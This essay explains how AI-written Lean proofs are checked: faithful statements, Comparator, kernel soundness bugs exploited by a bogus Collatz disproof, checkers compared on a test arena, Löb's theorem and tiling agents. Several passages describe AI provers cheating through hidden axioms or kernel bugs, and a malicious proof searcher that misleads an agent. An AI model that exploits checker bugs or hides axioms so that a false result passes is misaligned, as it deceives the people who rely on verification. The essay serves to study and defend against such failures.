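This method doesn't work for much of modern mathematics. Browning and colleagues judged that, of 207 papers published in the *Annals* since 2020, Mathlib already had all the definitions for the main theorems of only 40. For another 30, writing the definitions would be a major research project. A writer who uses only standard definitions can also still get a statement wrong by forgetting a convention, as Buzzard's false version of Fermat's theorem shows.

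AI-written libraries can fill the gaps, but they are somewhat harder to trust. According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), Tau Ceti treats a new AI-written definition as untrusted at first. Confidence in the definition grows as reviewers look for faults in it and other results come to depend on it.

### What comparator compares

Another remedy is to keep the statement in a file that the prover cannot change. Lean's *Comparator* automates the comparison between that file and the finished proof:

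1. The observer writes a challenge file with the statement, any definitions it needs, and Lean's placeholder where the proof would go.
2. The prover supplies a solution file with a theorem of the same name and a complete proof.
3. Comparator compiles the code in a sandbox and exports it.
4. It checks that the theorem is the same in both files, including every definition that the statement depends on.
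5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the observer has permitted, normally Mathlib's three.
6. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the observer wants, through Nanoda as well.

Without the comparison of definitions, a solution file could define "prime" to mean "odd". Its theorem that there are infinitely many primes would then match the challenge word for word, but the proof would only show that there are infinitely many odd numbers.

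Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file states the intended theorem. The file that states only Corollary 5.4, instead of Lech's conjecture, is in OpenAI's folder of comparator challenges. A proof that passes this challenge establishes only the corollary. When the prover writes the challenge, the observer still has to read the challenge file, although comparator greatly reduces how much there is to read.

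It also helps to settle the statement before anyone tries to prove it. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* describes a project in which two reviewers other than the author must first approve each statement. The project then records a hash of the statement so nobody can change it unnoticed to fit the proof they found.

### Testing a statement by its consequences

An observer can also test a statement by trying specific values, as a programmer tests a program. For example, a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample to the false version of Fermat's theorem. Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to try special cases and to look for an easy proof or disproof of the whole theorem, since either would suggest a mistake in the statement.

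*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes an automatic test for problems with exactly one answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. For example, if a problem asks for the largest number with some property and the translation leaves out "largest", Lean will accept a correct proof for any number with the property.

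The test flagged 225 statements. Two AI judges agreed that 187 of them were unfaithful and 17 were faithful, but reversed all 17 "faithful" verdicts when told that Lean had accepted two answers. In the main experiment, the test flagged only 5.4 percent of statements. It misses any mistranslation that still has a single answer, and any for which the prover fails to find a second proof.

Eigner and colleagues suggest changing one hypothesis at a time and rerunning the check. If the proof still works without a condition that ought to matter, something is wrong. These tests only find the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to test for.

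### Translating the claim twice

Two people or AI systems can separately translate the same claim into Lean, and a prover can then try to show that the two versions are equivalent. Eigner and colleagues require each translator to start from the original words, because a translator who starts from someone else's code will copy any misreading in it.

People also use a tool to translate each formal version back into a sentence, which they compare with the claim. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows a human the paper's statement, the Lean version, and a translation of the Lean version by an AI that hasn't seen the paper. Even so, mismatched statements were the most common problem in that project. The translation back can also contain errors, including one that cancels the original error and so hides the mismatch.

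Agreement between AI systems can be evidence that a translation is faithful, although Eigner and colleagues hold that it never is, because two systems with the same misreading will agree. If two translators each misread 10 percent of claims, independently, both will misread the same claim only 1 percent of the time. But AI models tend to resemble one another, and if they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10 percent. The value of a second translation depends on where the models fall between these extremes, which is hard to measure.

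AI judges of single translations are also unreliable. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9 percent of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weakened. GPT-6 Sol approved no bad statements but only 52.4 percent of the good ones. The answer keys for such tests can also be wrong. *Fyan* (2026) rechecked a benchmark of 300 statements and reclassified 56 from faithful to unfaithful.

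### When a proof is evidence for its own statement

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the classification of finite simple groups is correctly stated in Tau Ceti. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a given list. Suppose the library's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, unless another entry covered it. The statement would be false, and a sound checker would not accept any proof of it. A successful proof therefore rules out this kind of mistake for every group on the list.

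A valid proof does not rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier. If the library's definition of "simple" were too narrow, the theorem would cover fewer groups. If one entry on the list were too broad, it could include groups that should have their own entries. In both cases the statement would still be true and provable.

How much a proof should reassure the observer depends on how hard the correct theorem is to prove. Suppose the observer initially gives a statement a 70 percent chance of being right, a 20 percent chance of being false through some slip, and a 10 percent chance of being too weak. A proof rules out that the statement is false. If the prover can prove any true statement, the chance that the statement is right rises to 70/80, or 87.5 percent. But if the prover always proves the weak version and proves the right one only one time in 20, the chance falls to 3.5/13.5, or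 about 26 percent.

An unexpected proof of a very hard theorem can be a reason to reread the statement. The proof's length may help show whether the statement is the intended one. The known proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to over ten thousand pages, and a Lean proof that needed only a small fraction of that would be suspicious. A proof is also weaker evidence for the intended theorem if the prover wrote the definitions itself, since it could have changed them, deliberately or not, until a proof went through.

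## Errors in the checker itself

A bug in the checker can let through a proof of a false statement, however carefully the observer has read that statement. Apart from the axioms, somebody who trusts a Lean proof relies on:

- *The kernel's code.* One missing check among its thousands of lines may be enough to let a false proof through.
- *The compiler and the runtime.* The compiler turns the kernel's code into machine instructions, and the runtime manages memory while they run. A fault in either can make a correct kernel give a wrong answer.
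- *The hardware.* A failing memory chip could turn a "reject" into an "accept". This is unlikely to happen on two machines, so a second run removes most of the risk.
- *The file.* The file that passed the check has to be the one that the prover published. The observer can make sure of this by downloading the published file and checking it again.

Faults occur in the software beneath a proved program. Ten AI agents built the file-compression program lean-zip and proved it correct, but kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a memory bug in the Lean runtime that lean-zip runs on.

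A proof can also rely on the compiler directly, by having Lean run compiled code and accept the result without checking it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short bogus proof of this kind. Lean's command for listing axioms exposed it by showing an axiom besides Mathlib's usual three.

### A bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

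On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It had no placeholders, and both the official kernel and Nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in the official kernel and reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that cannot have a proof. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could also have been used to prove the conjecture true, and Kumar's file gave no evidence either way. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day.

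In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, De Moura (2026) explains that two unrelated bugs let the disproof through. The official kernel skipped a check on one part of certain complicated type definitions. Nanoda made that check but lacked a different one. Nanoda's bug and its fix had both been public for a week, but the copy that accepted the disproof was out of date.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of Nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs came to light in the same month because models had just become good enough to find them.

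Nobody writing proofs in the ordinary way could have triggered the bug in the official kernel by accident, because Lean's front end would have rejected the faulty definition. A prover had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. According to Lean's release notes, Comparator did not protect against the bug because it relies on the same kernel.

### The search for more bugs

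Before the Collatz bug, Lean had fixed another kernel bug on 22 July. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect proofs checked with comparator.

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more bugs. De Moura published a second postmortem, on this search, on 24 August. The table draws on the first postmortem and Lean's release notes of 21 August, and shows how Nanoda handled each bug.

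| Fault in official Lean | Nanoda |
|---|---|
| Missing check on type definitions (Collatz) | did not share the bug, but an old version accepted the disproof because of another |
| Mistakes Selsam had found by 1 August | caught all of them |
| Faulty reuse of earlier comparisons | rejected both bogus proofs that an OpenAI agent built |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a statement | accepted the bogus proof |
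| Memory corruption in the runtime, on machines with at least 18 GB free | unaffected |

Lean stopped using old versions of GMP, the library it uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because they gave wrong results in rare cases. A kernel that does not use GMP would have caught the resulting errors.

De Moura expects more of this, commenting that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted in Openwall, 2026). By November, Buzzard was arguing on Xena against concluding either that any result with Lean code must be correct or that Lean verification provides hardly any evidence after such a bug.

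The second conclusion depends on how likely a prover is to look for a bug instead of a proof. Breitner (2026) calls this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche*. He has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, only "publicity stunts" that made it look that way. This is mildly reassuring, but agents have had easier ways to cheat, such as the hidden axioms in Meta's textbook project. Once an observer blocks those, agents have more to gain from attacking the kernel.

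### When a second checker helps

The error rates of two checkers, like those of two translators of the same claim, multiply only if their errors are independent. If they are independent, two checkers that each wrongly accept one bogus proof in 1,000 would both accept only one in a million, and adding a third with the same error rate would reduce that to one in a billion.

Without independence, the calculation has to use the second checker's error rate on the proofs that have already fooled the first:

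P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

If two checkers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and the second shares a tenth of the first one's errors, the chance that both are wrong is about 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times higher than if their errors were independent. Adding more checkers with the same shared errors barely lowers it.

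Checkers can share errors because they share code. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the Collatz bug too, because its code for handling type definitions was ported from the official kernel. Programmers working separately can also make the same mistake or follow the same faulty design. And if Lean's logic were inconsistent, every checker that implemented it faithfully would accept a proof of `False`.

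Results from the Lean Kernel Arena suggest that different checkers' errors are not independent. In late November, Lean listed 36 checkers there, including ones in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, with 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones to test them on. Twenty-seven checkers accepted no invalid proofs. The other nine made 29 wrong acceptances out of a possible 873, or about 3 percent, but six of them accepted the same invalid proof. If their errors were independent, the chance of that happening on at least one of the 97 tests would be roughly one in 100,000.

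Some of the six are probably related, such as nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran. But some parts of Lean's logic are also harder to implement than others, and programmers are likely to make mistakes in the same places. Two of the 36 entries, kefir and kefir-wasm, are built from the same version of the same code. The 36 entries therefore provide much less assurance than 36 independent checkers would.

A hostile prover searches for a bogus proof that the checker will accept, so an error rate of one in 1,000 on random bogus proofs offers little comfort. The risk depends on whether each checker has a bug that the prover can find. If there is a 10 percent chance that each checker has such a bug, independently of the others, the prover can fool two checkers with a probability of at most 1 percent, and five with a probability of at most one in 100,000. These are upper limits because a single proof has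 to exploit all the bugs at once, as Kumar's disproof did with bugs in two checkers.

Keeping the checker up to date matters more against such a prover, because each published fix reveals a weakness in older copies. Comparator's public website now runs Nanoda by default, and Lean's developers check for new versions of Nanoda daily.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Even a perfect score in the arena rules out only the faults that somebody has written a test for. The alternative is to prove that whatever a checker accepts is true, as Philipp's agents did for checkers of SAT refutations.

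Breitner first tried a less ambitious approach, asking Claude on 30 July to modify Nanoda so that it justified every step of every check in a small LCF-style system for set theory. Nobody would have to prove the program correct, because each run would produce evidence for its own result, as a certifying algorithm does. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he abandoned the approach.

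The checker that succeeded was con-leche. Claude wrote the program and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each value as a member of a set. Whenever con-leche accepts t as a proof of P, the set for P contains the object that t stands for. The set for `False` is empty, so if the set theory used in the argument is consistent, con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`.

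The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and the kernel's bugs would matter here only if the proof exploited one. Nanoda also accepts con-leche's own code, which is one of the arena's valid tests.

The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the Lean compiler and runtime needed to run it. Breitner therefore had AI translate the program into a Rust version called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. A fault in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so running both programs protects well against such faults, but not at all against a mistake in the consistency theorem, on which both depend.

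In Lean4lean, an older and larger project, Mario Carneiro is formalising Lean's type theory and proving that the checker implements it. In August the consistency proof did not yet cover the type definitions, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura says finishing that part would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the whole verification within a few months, and on 3 December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the theory, though nobody had published the result. Lean4lean follows the official C++ kernel closely, so verifying it would also give more evidence about that kernel than con-leche's proof can.

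These checkers cost the observer little in speed. The arena estimates processor time on Mathlib from the number of instructions executed.

| Checker | Language | Verified | Time on Mathlib | Valid tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | no | 33.7 min | 150 of 150 |
| Nanoda | Rust | no | 16.0 min | 148 |
| con-leche | Lean | yes | 17.0 min | 144 |
| con-ron | Rust | yes | 9.6 min | 144 |
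| lean4lean | Lean | in progress | 40.3 min | 143 |

In October, con-leche used 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib, and by late November it used about half as many. Lean4lean is about 20 percent slower than the official kernel, which is the low end of the 20 to 50 percent slowdown that *Lean4Lean* reported in 2024. The fastest checker in the arena, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds but is unverified.

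The last column shows valid tests that the checkers failed to accept. Con-leche and con-ron declined six each, and lean4lean wrongly rejected seven, including a large development on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. As with Philipp's LRAT checker, the proof covers soundness but not completeness. An observer who requires all five checkers to accept will sometimes turn away a valid proof and have to find out why.

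Since October, a single Lean command has been able to export a development and run all five checkers on it in a sandbox. It also runs a variant of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. According to the arena's figures, the five checkers together take just under two hours of processor time to check all of Mathlib.

### Smaller kernels or more of them

On 30 July, two days after the fix, Paulson took the Collatz episode as evidence against independent checkers, since he knew of none that had caught an error a kernel missed. Nanoda has since rejected several bogus proofs that the official kernel accepted. But Selsam's team already knew those proofs were bogus, so the rejections kept no one from believing a false theorem. De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the Collatz disproof. He argues that it required two distinct bugs in two programs, and that an up-to-date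 Nanoda would have stopped it.

Paulson also blames the size of Lean's kernel. The Collatz bug involved nested inductive types, which are data types defined in terms of themselves inside other data types. Several soundness bugs in Rocq came from another built-in facility, pattern matching in recursive functions. The HOL systems keep such facilities outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot create a contradiction. Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to anyone who cares most about soundness. He admits that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, and more than HOL Light or HOL4.

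The Collatz bug fits this diagnosis well. Breitner finds the theory of nested types plausible but agrees that implementing them takes "hairy bookkeeping". The GMP faults also fit, since HOL systems can derive their arithmetic instead of trusting a library. Memory corruption in the runtime doesn't fit, because even a tiny kernel needs a runtime.

De Moura's case for Lean's design is that the kernel can check proofs in isolation. After the episode, some people proposed restricting the programs that users can run inside Lean. He calls this misguided, because an attacker can bypass Lean's front end anyway, and the kernel must be able to reject bad input by itself, in its own process. Stored proof objects make this possible, whereas in an LCF system tactics normally run in the same process as the kernel. Isolation was enough to block the bug fixed on 22 July, but the Collatz bug and, according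 to the Lean project, some others survived export to a separate process, where only a different checker could catch them.

Lean's developers have taken up part of Paulson's advice. The tool lean-inductive-models, a by-product of Breitner's abandoned checker, constructs any Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the result follows the expected rules. It caught both of the OpenAI agent's bogus proofs that relied on faulty comparisons. Arthur Adjedj is reworking the official kernel and writing simpler ones, and Breitner is updating con-leche and its proof to match.

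## Trusting the theory, and trusting proofs not yet seen

Even a checker with no bugs confirms only that a statement follows from the axioms and rules of a theory. If an axiom is false, a valid derivation can end in a false statement.

To be trusted, a theory must at least be *consistent*, meaning that it has no derivation of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a derivation in an inconsistent theory is no evidence that its conclusion is true. A stronger requirement is that the theory prove only true statements. Logicians call such a theory *sound*, but this is a different property from the soundness of a checker.

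### Consistent theories that prove falsehoods

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can recognise its axioms. One such theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. Suppose someone adds the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. A contradiction in the enlarged theory would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, even though it proves a falsehood. It proves that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA, but for each particular number (0, 1, 2 and so on), it also proves that the number does not code such a derivation.

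For many statements, a theory only has to be consistent for us to trust its proofs. Suppose a theory with basic arithmetic proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the theorem were false. Then some positive whole numbers would satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2. The theory could prove this by calculation, so it would be inconsistent. The same argument works for any claim about all whole numbers if a calculation can settle each case.

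It fails for the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. If the conjecture is false, there is a last pair, but no calculation with particular numbers can show that it is the last. A consistent theory could therefore prove the conjecture even if the conjecture were false.

In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) asked how much reason a Lean proof gives us to believe a statement like this. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro had shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC (the standard axioms for sets) plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" is consistent. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. But ZFC is also consistent exactly when "ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent" is, and Bresolin and Mamino note that a proof in the second theory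 would hardly persuade anybody.

They therefore proved the stronger result that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. So a mathematician who believes the axioms of the extended set theory should also believe a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. The result doesn't cover statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

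Lean's command for listing axioms shows only part of what the observer is assuming, because it leaves out Lean's built-in rules. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the command printed only the usual three axioms for that proof: `propext` (equivalent statements are equal), `Classical.choice` (one can pick an element of any nonempty type) and `Quot.sound` (related elements become equal in a quotient). Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, replaced all three with the assumption that every statement is either true or false, and the built-in rules were still enough to prove that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is consistent. ZF cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so an observer who avoids the three axioms may still be assuming a great deal.

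### Consistency relative to another theory

A theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust it, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. Gödel's theorem matters more because it implies that weaker theories cannot prove the consistency of stronger ones. ZFC proves everything PA proves, so if ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, PA cannot prove ZFC's consistency either. David Hilbert had hoped to justify all of mathematics by proving its consistency in a weak theory.

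The remaining option is a proof of *relative consistency*, which shows that one theory is consistent if another is. The usual method is to use objects from the second theory to build a model, a structure in which every axiom of the first theory holds. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL over a set-theoretic universe*, did this in Isabelle for a version of higher-order logic with infinitely many individuals, which they interpreted as the finite numbers of set theory. No finite model would work, so they needed set-theoretic assumptions beyond plain Isabelle/HOL. As they state, the guarantee is only relative, so a proof like this can't help someone who already doubts set theory.

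The correctness proof of the Lean checker con-leche is relative too. As de Moura notes, it assumes that the set theory in which it models Lean is consistent. The proof is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked it, and people turn to con-leche partly because they doubt that kernel.

The proof needs an assumption like the one about set theory. If Lean could prove without one that a checker for its whole logic never accepts a proof of `False`, it would have proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

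The circularity limits what con-leche's proof can establish. If Lean's logic were inconsistent, Lean could prove con-leche correct whether or not it was, so Lean's acceptance of the proof cannot answer worries about flaws in that logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) nevertheless presents the proof as an answer to those worries. The mathematical argument is better evidence, because people can read and judge it without running Lean. It follows a model of Lean that Carneiro described in 2019.

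The proof is much stronger evidence against programming mistakes. If Lean's logic is consistent and the official kernel is right about just this one proof, the observer can rely on con-leche to check millions of others, including any that exploit a bug in the official kernel.

Verifying a Lean kernel outside Lean could also avoid the circularity. Bresolin and Mamino suggest formalising Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant built directly on set theory. This would provide both a verified kernel and a way to translate many Lean proofs into set theory, though the observer would still have to trust the set theory.

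### Löb's theorem

An observer who accepts a theory T and has checked a derivation of P in T needs no further principle to accept P. Every step uses an axiom or rule that the observer already accepts, and the observer could have written the same steps.

Deciding in advance to believe whatever some system will prove in T is different, because it takes a general principle, "if P is provable in T, then P", for every statement P that might come up. Most people who accept T would grant this principle. But Gödel pointed out in a 1951 lecture, quoted in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, that anyone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that it is consistent, and so knows something that doesn't follow from the axioms.

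A reasoner that has only T cannot derive the principle. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P. So T proves the principle only for statements it already proves.

Write □P for "P is provable in T", and A → B for "if A, then B". The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts, which hold for PA and for stronger theories:

- *Checking*: if T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can confirm a derivation by calculation.
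- *Joining*: T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. One puts the two derivations end to end and adds a step of modus ponens.
- *Checking inside T*: T proves □A → □□A.

Gödel's coding of sentences as numbers also lets us write a self-referential sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → (□S → P) | how S was built |
| 2 | □S → (□□S → □P) | line 1, by checking and joining |
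| 3 | □S → □□S | checking inside T |
| 4 | □S → □P | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □P → P | the assumption of the theorem |
| 6 | □S → P | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | S | line 6 is equivalent to S |
| 8 | □S | line 7, by checking |
| 9 | P | lines 6 and 8 |

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb's version replaces "true" with "provable", and it is a theorem instead of a paradox because line 5 has to be assumed.

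Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is 0 = 1. If T proves its own consistency, it proves that 0 = 1 is not provable, and therefore also proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", since an "if" statement with a false condition is true. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that Löb's theorem also holds when □P means "the agent knows P" rather than "P is provable", if knowledge meets the same conditions as provability. An agent that accepted "if I know P, then P" for every P would then end up accepting every statement.

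### Approving a smarter successor

Löb's theorem became a problem in alignment theory because an AI system that rewrites itself or builds a replacement has to approve reasoning that has not happened yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which can approve successors built like themselves. In a 2015 paper introduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call reliable reasoning about a more intelligent future version *Vingean reflection*. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as intelligent as the successor, so a less intelligent agent has to reason about those actions in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but considered proofs the best available model of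 such reasoning.

Suppose an agent reasons in T and is considering a successor that will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that whenever the successor takes an action a, the statement "a is safe" is provable in T. To conclude from this that a is safe, the agent needs Löb's principle again, with "a is safe" as P, and T supplies it only for actions that T already proves safe. The agent would therefore have to work out its successor's proofs in advance. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. Requiring a proof of safety for every self-modification does not avoid the obstacle, because the obstacle arises from that requirement.

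One way around this is for each successor to use a weaker theory. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, call this descending trust. A theory T₁₀₀ proves that whatever T₉₉ proves is true, T₉₉ proves the same of T₉₈, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, but each generation can prove less than the one before, and the chain ends after a hundred steps. The chain still ends if it starts from an infinite ordinal, a number beyond all the counting numbers, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

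Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an infinite chain of theories in which each theory Tₙ has an axiom that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Without a restriction on this axiom, T₀ can add one to every index in its own derivations and turn them into derivations in T₁. It then proves that its own theorems are true, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent. They therefore made the axiom in Tₙ apply only if the number n does not code a derivation of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, this condition holds for every n, and each theory can confirm it for any particular n by calculation. T₀ cannot prove it for all n at once, so it can no longer turn its derivations into derivations in T₁ this way. But T₀ can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition always held, so it proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent built this way has a consistent theory but a false belief, much like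 PA with the false axiom.

Another proposal, which Kumar and Fallenstein call model polymorphism, uses a natural number κ whose size the agent doesn't know. If κ is above 0 and T proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. At time t, the agent requires safety only until time t + κ. Its successor acts one step later and so has to prove safety until t + 1 + κ. Replacing κ with κ − 1 turns this into t + κ, which is what the agent required. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* argues that no later agent will discover that κ is too small, because no agent in the chain learns anything about κ. The agents give up any guarantee beyond time t + κ, and it's hard to see why an agent should care about safety until a date it knows nothing about.

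Nik Weaver replied to the tiling paper within months, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He added to PA a new predicate, "assertible", that lets a theory in effect affirm its own soundness, provided one doesn't assume that every sentence either is assertible or isn't. Even with this predicate, giving a second agent general permission to act remained harder than approving a particular action. Weaver suggested letting the second agent think but not act or, for a machine that modifies itself, restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

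A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, proposed a similar restriction. Developers would fix the learning algorithm and let only what it learns become more powerful. The system would then never have to approve a new way of reasoning, but it also could not improve how it reasons. The Löbian obstacle matters much less to developers who can accept that limit. It matters most for systems that rewrite themselves many times without supervision. If each of a billion rewrites had a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error, about a thousand would go wrong, so ordinary confidence in each rewrite would not be enough.

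### The suggester and the verifier

Kumar and Fallenstein's design for a self-modifying agent divides the work much as a prover and an observer do. A *suggester*, which can be as sophisticated as anybody likes and needs no trust, proposes actions. A small *verifier* decides whether to take them. At each step:

1. The verifier runs a simple default policy, which gives a default action and a program to run next.
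2. It passes these to the suggester along with the latest observation.
3. The suggester returns another action and program, with a theorem that they lead to a result at least as good as the default.
4. The verifier checks that the theorem has the required form. If so, it uses the suggestion, and otherwise it keeps the default.

For a single ordinary action, the verifier checks one proof and needs no general principle. When the suggested program is another suggester and verifier, the theorem must cover every proof the new verifier will accept, so the Löbian obstacle returns. Kumar and Fallenstein used model polymorphism to deal with this obstacle.

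They tried to build such an agent in the proof assistant HOL. They formalised Botworld, a toy world in which robots can construct, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another, with the robots' programs written in the language CakeML. They originally planned a robot that would turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same design. The project instead became a study of how far theorem-proving technology was from achieving this. Kumar estimated that finishing would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the software the project relied on.

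That estimate dates from 2017, when people wrote nearly all formal proofs by hand. AI agents can now write proofs of millions of lines, so the labour is probably no longer the main difficulty. Kumar and Fallenstein also list the need for specifications, and writing those is harder to hand over to AI. The general idea still has supporters. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that programs able to modify themselves should have to supply a proof with each modification, and that this could suit self-improving AI.

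### A valid proof that leads to a bad choice

An agent can check every proof correctly and still choose badly. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* gives a small program in which this happens. (UDT, updateless decision theory, is a theory of how an agent should choose when other parts of the world may depend on its program.) The agent gets 5 points if it chooses action 1 and 10 points if it chooses anything else. It can see the code of its world:

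```
world():
    if agent() == 1: return 5
    return 10

agent():
    proof = searcher()
    if proof is valid and proves, for some a and u:
            "agent() == a implies world() == u, and
             agent() != a implies world() <= u"
        return a
    otherwise choose by some other method
```

The test seems sensible, because if action a gives u points and every other action gives at most u, then a looks like the best choice.

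A malicious searcher can exploit it. Let X be the statement "if the agent chooses 1, it gets 5 points, and if it does not choose 1, it gets at most 5". The searcher goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then gives that proof to the agent.

Suppose X is provable. Then the searcher will find a proof, and the agent will accept it, choose 1 and get 5 points. This makes the first half of X true. The second half is also true, because its condition, that the agent does not choose 1, is false. So if X is provable, X is true. This argument uses only the code of the programs, so the theory can prove it too. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so the searcher finds a proof and the agent gets 5 points when it could have had 10.

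The check was correct, and X is true, but only because the agent chose 1, and it chose 1 because of the proof. The agent needed to know how many points it *would* get from another action. "If the agent does not choose 1, it gets at most 5" uses a logical "if", so it is automatically true when the agent chooses 1, even if action 2 would earn a billion points. An observer who checks a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not have this problem, because the zeros of the zeta function do not depend on what the observer decides.

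A proof searcher can find X even if nobody designed it to mislead the agent. Suppose the world program runs a long computation before it returns the 10 points. A genuine proof that another action is better has to follow that computation, which makes the proof longer, but a proof of X can skip the computation. A searcher that tries short proofs first may therefore find X first. If the long computation ended in 0 points instead of 10, the same bad reasoning would lead the agent to the right action, and a test that looked only at the agent's choices would miss the fault.

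Some proof searchers are built to avoid the problem, and an agent can also avoid it by changing what it tries to prove. Kumar and Fallenstein's version of Botworld describes the world with a hole where the robot's action goes, and a function calculates what happens next for any action put in the hole. In the example, putting in 1 gives 5 points and putting in 2 gives 10, whatever the agent actually does, so a theory that proves only truths cannot prove that 2 gives at most 5. However, the designer has to know every place where the agent's choice enters the world. If another program predicts the agent by running a copy of its code, filling the hole changes the agent's action but not the prediction.

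## How the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) reports that a prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages. Alpöge chose not to publish that version and instead posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the archive, the code comprises 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, about seven times as many lines as Mathlib. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so nobody understood the proof well enough to vouch for it on that basis.

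Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions on Xena for anyone judging a Lean proof, particularly one written by an AI: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid rather than exploiting a bug in the kernel. Volunteers checked all four in about a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to each in a joint statement and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

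### Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis

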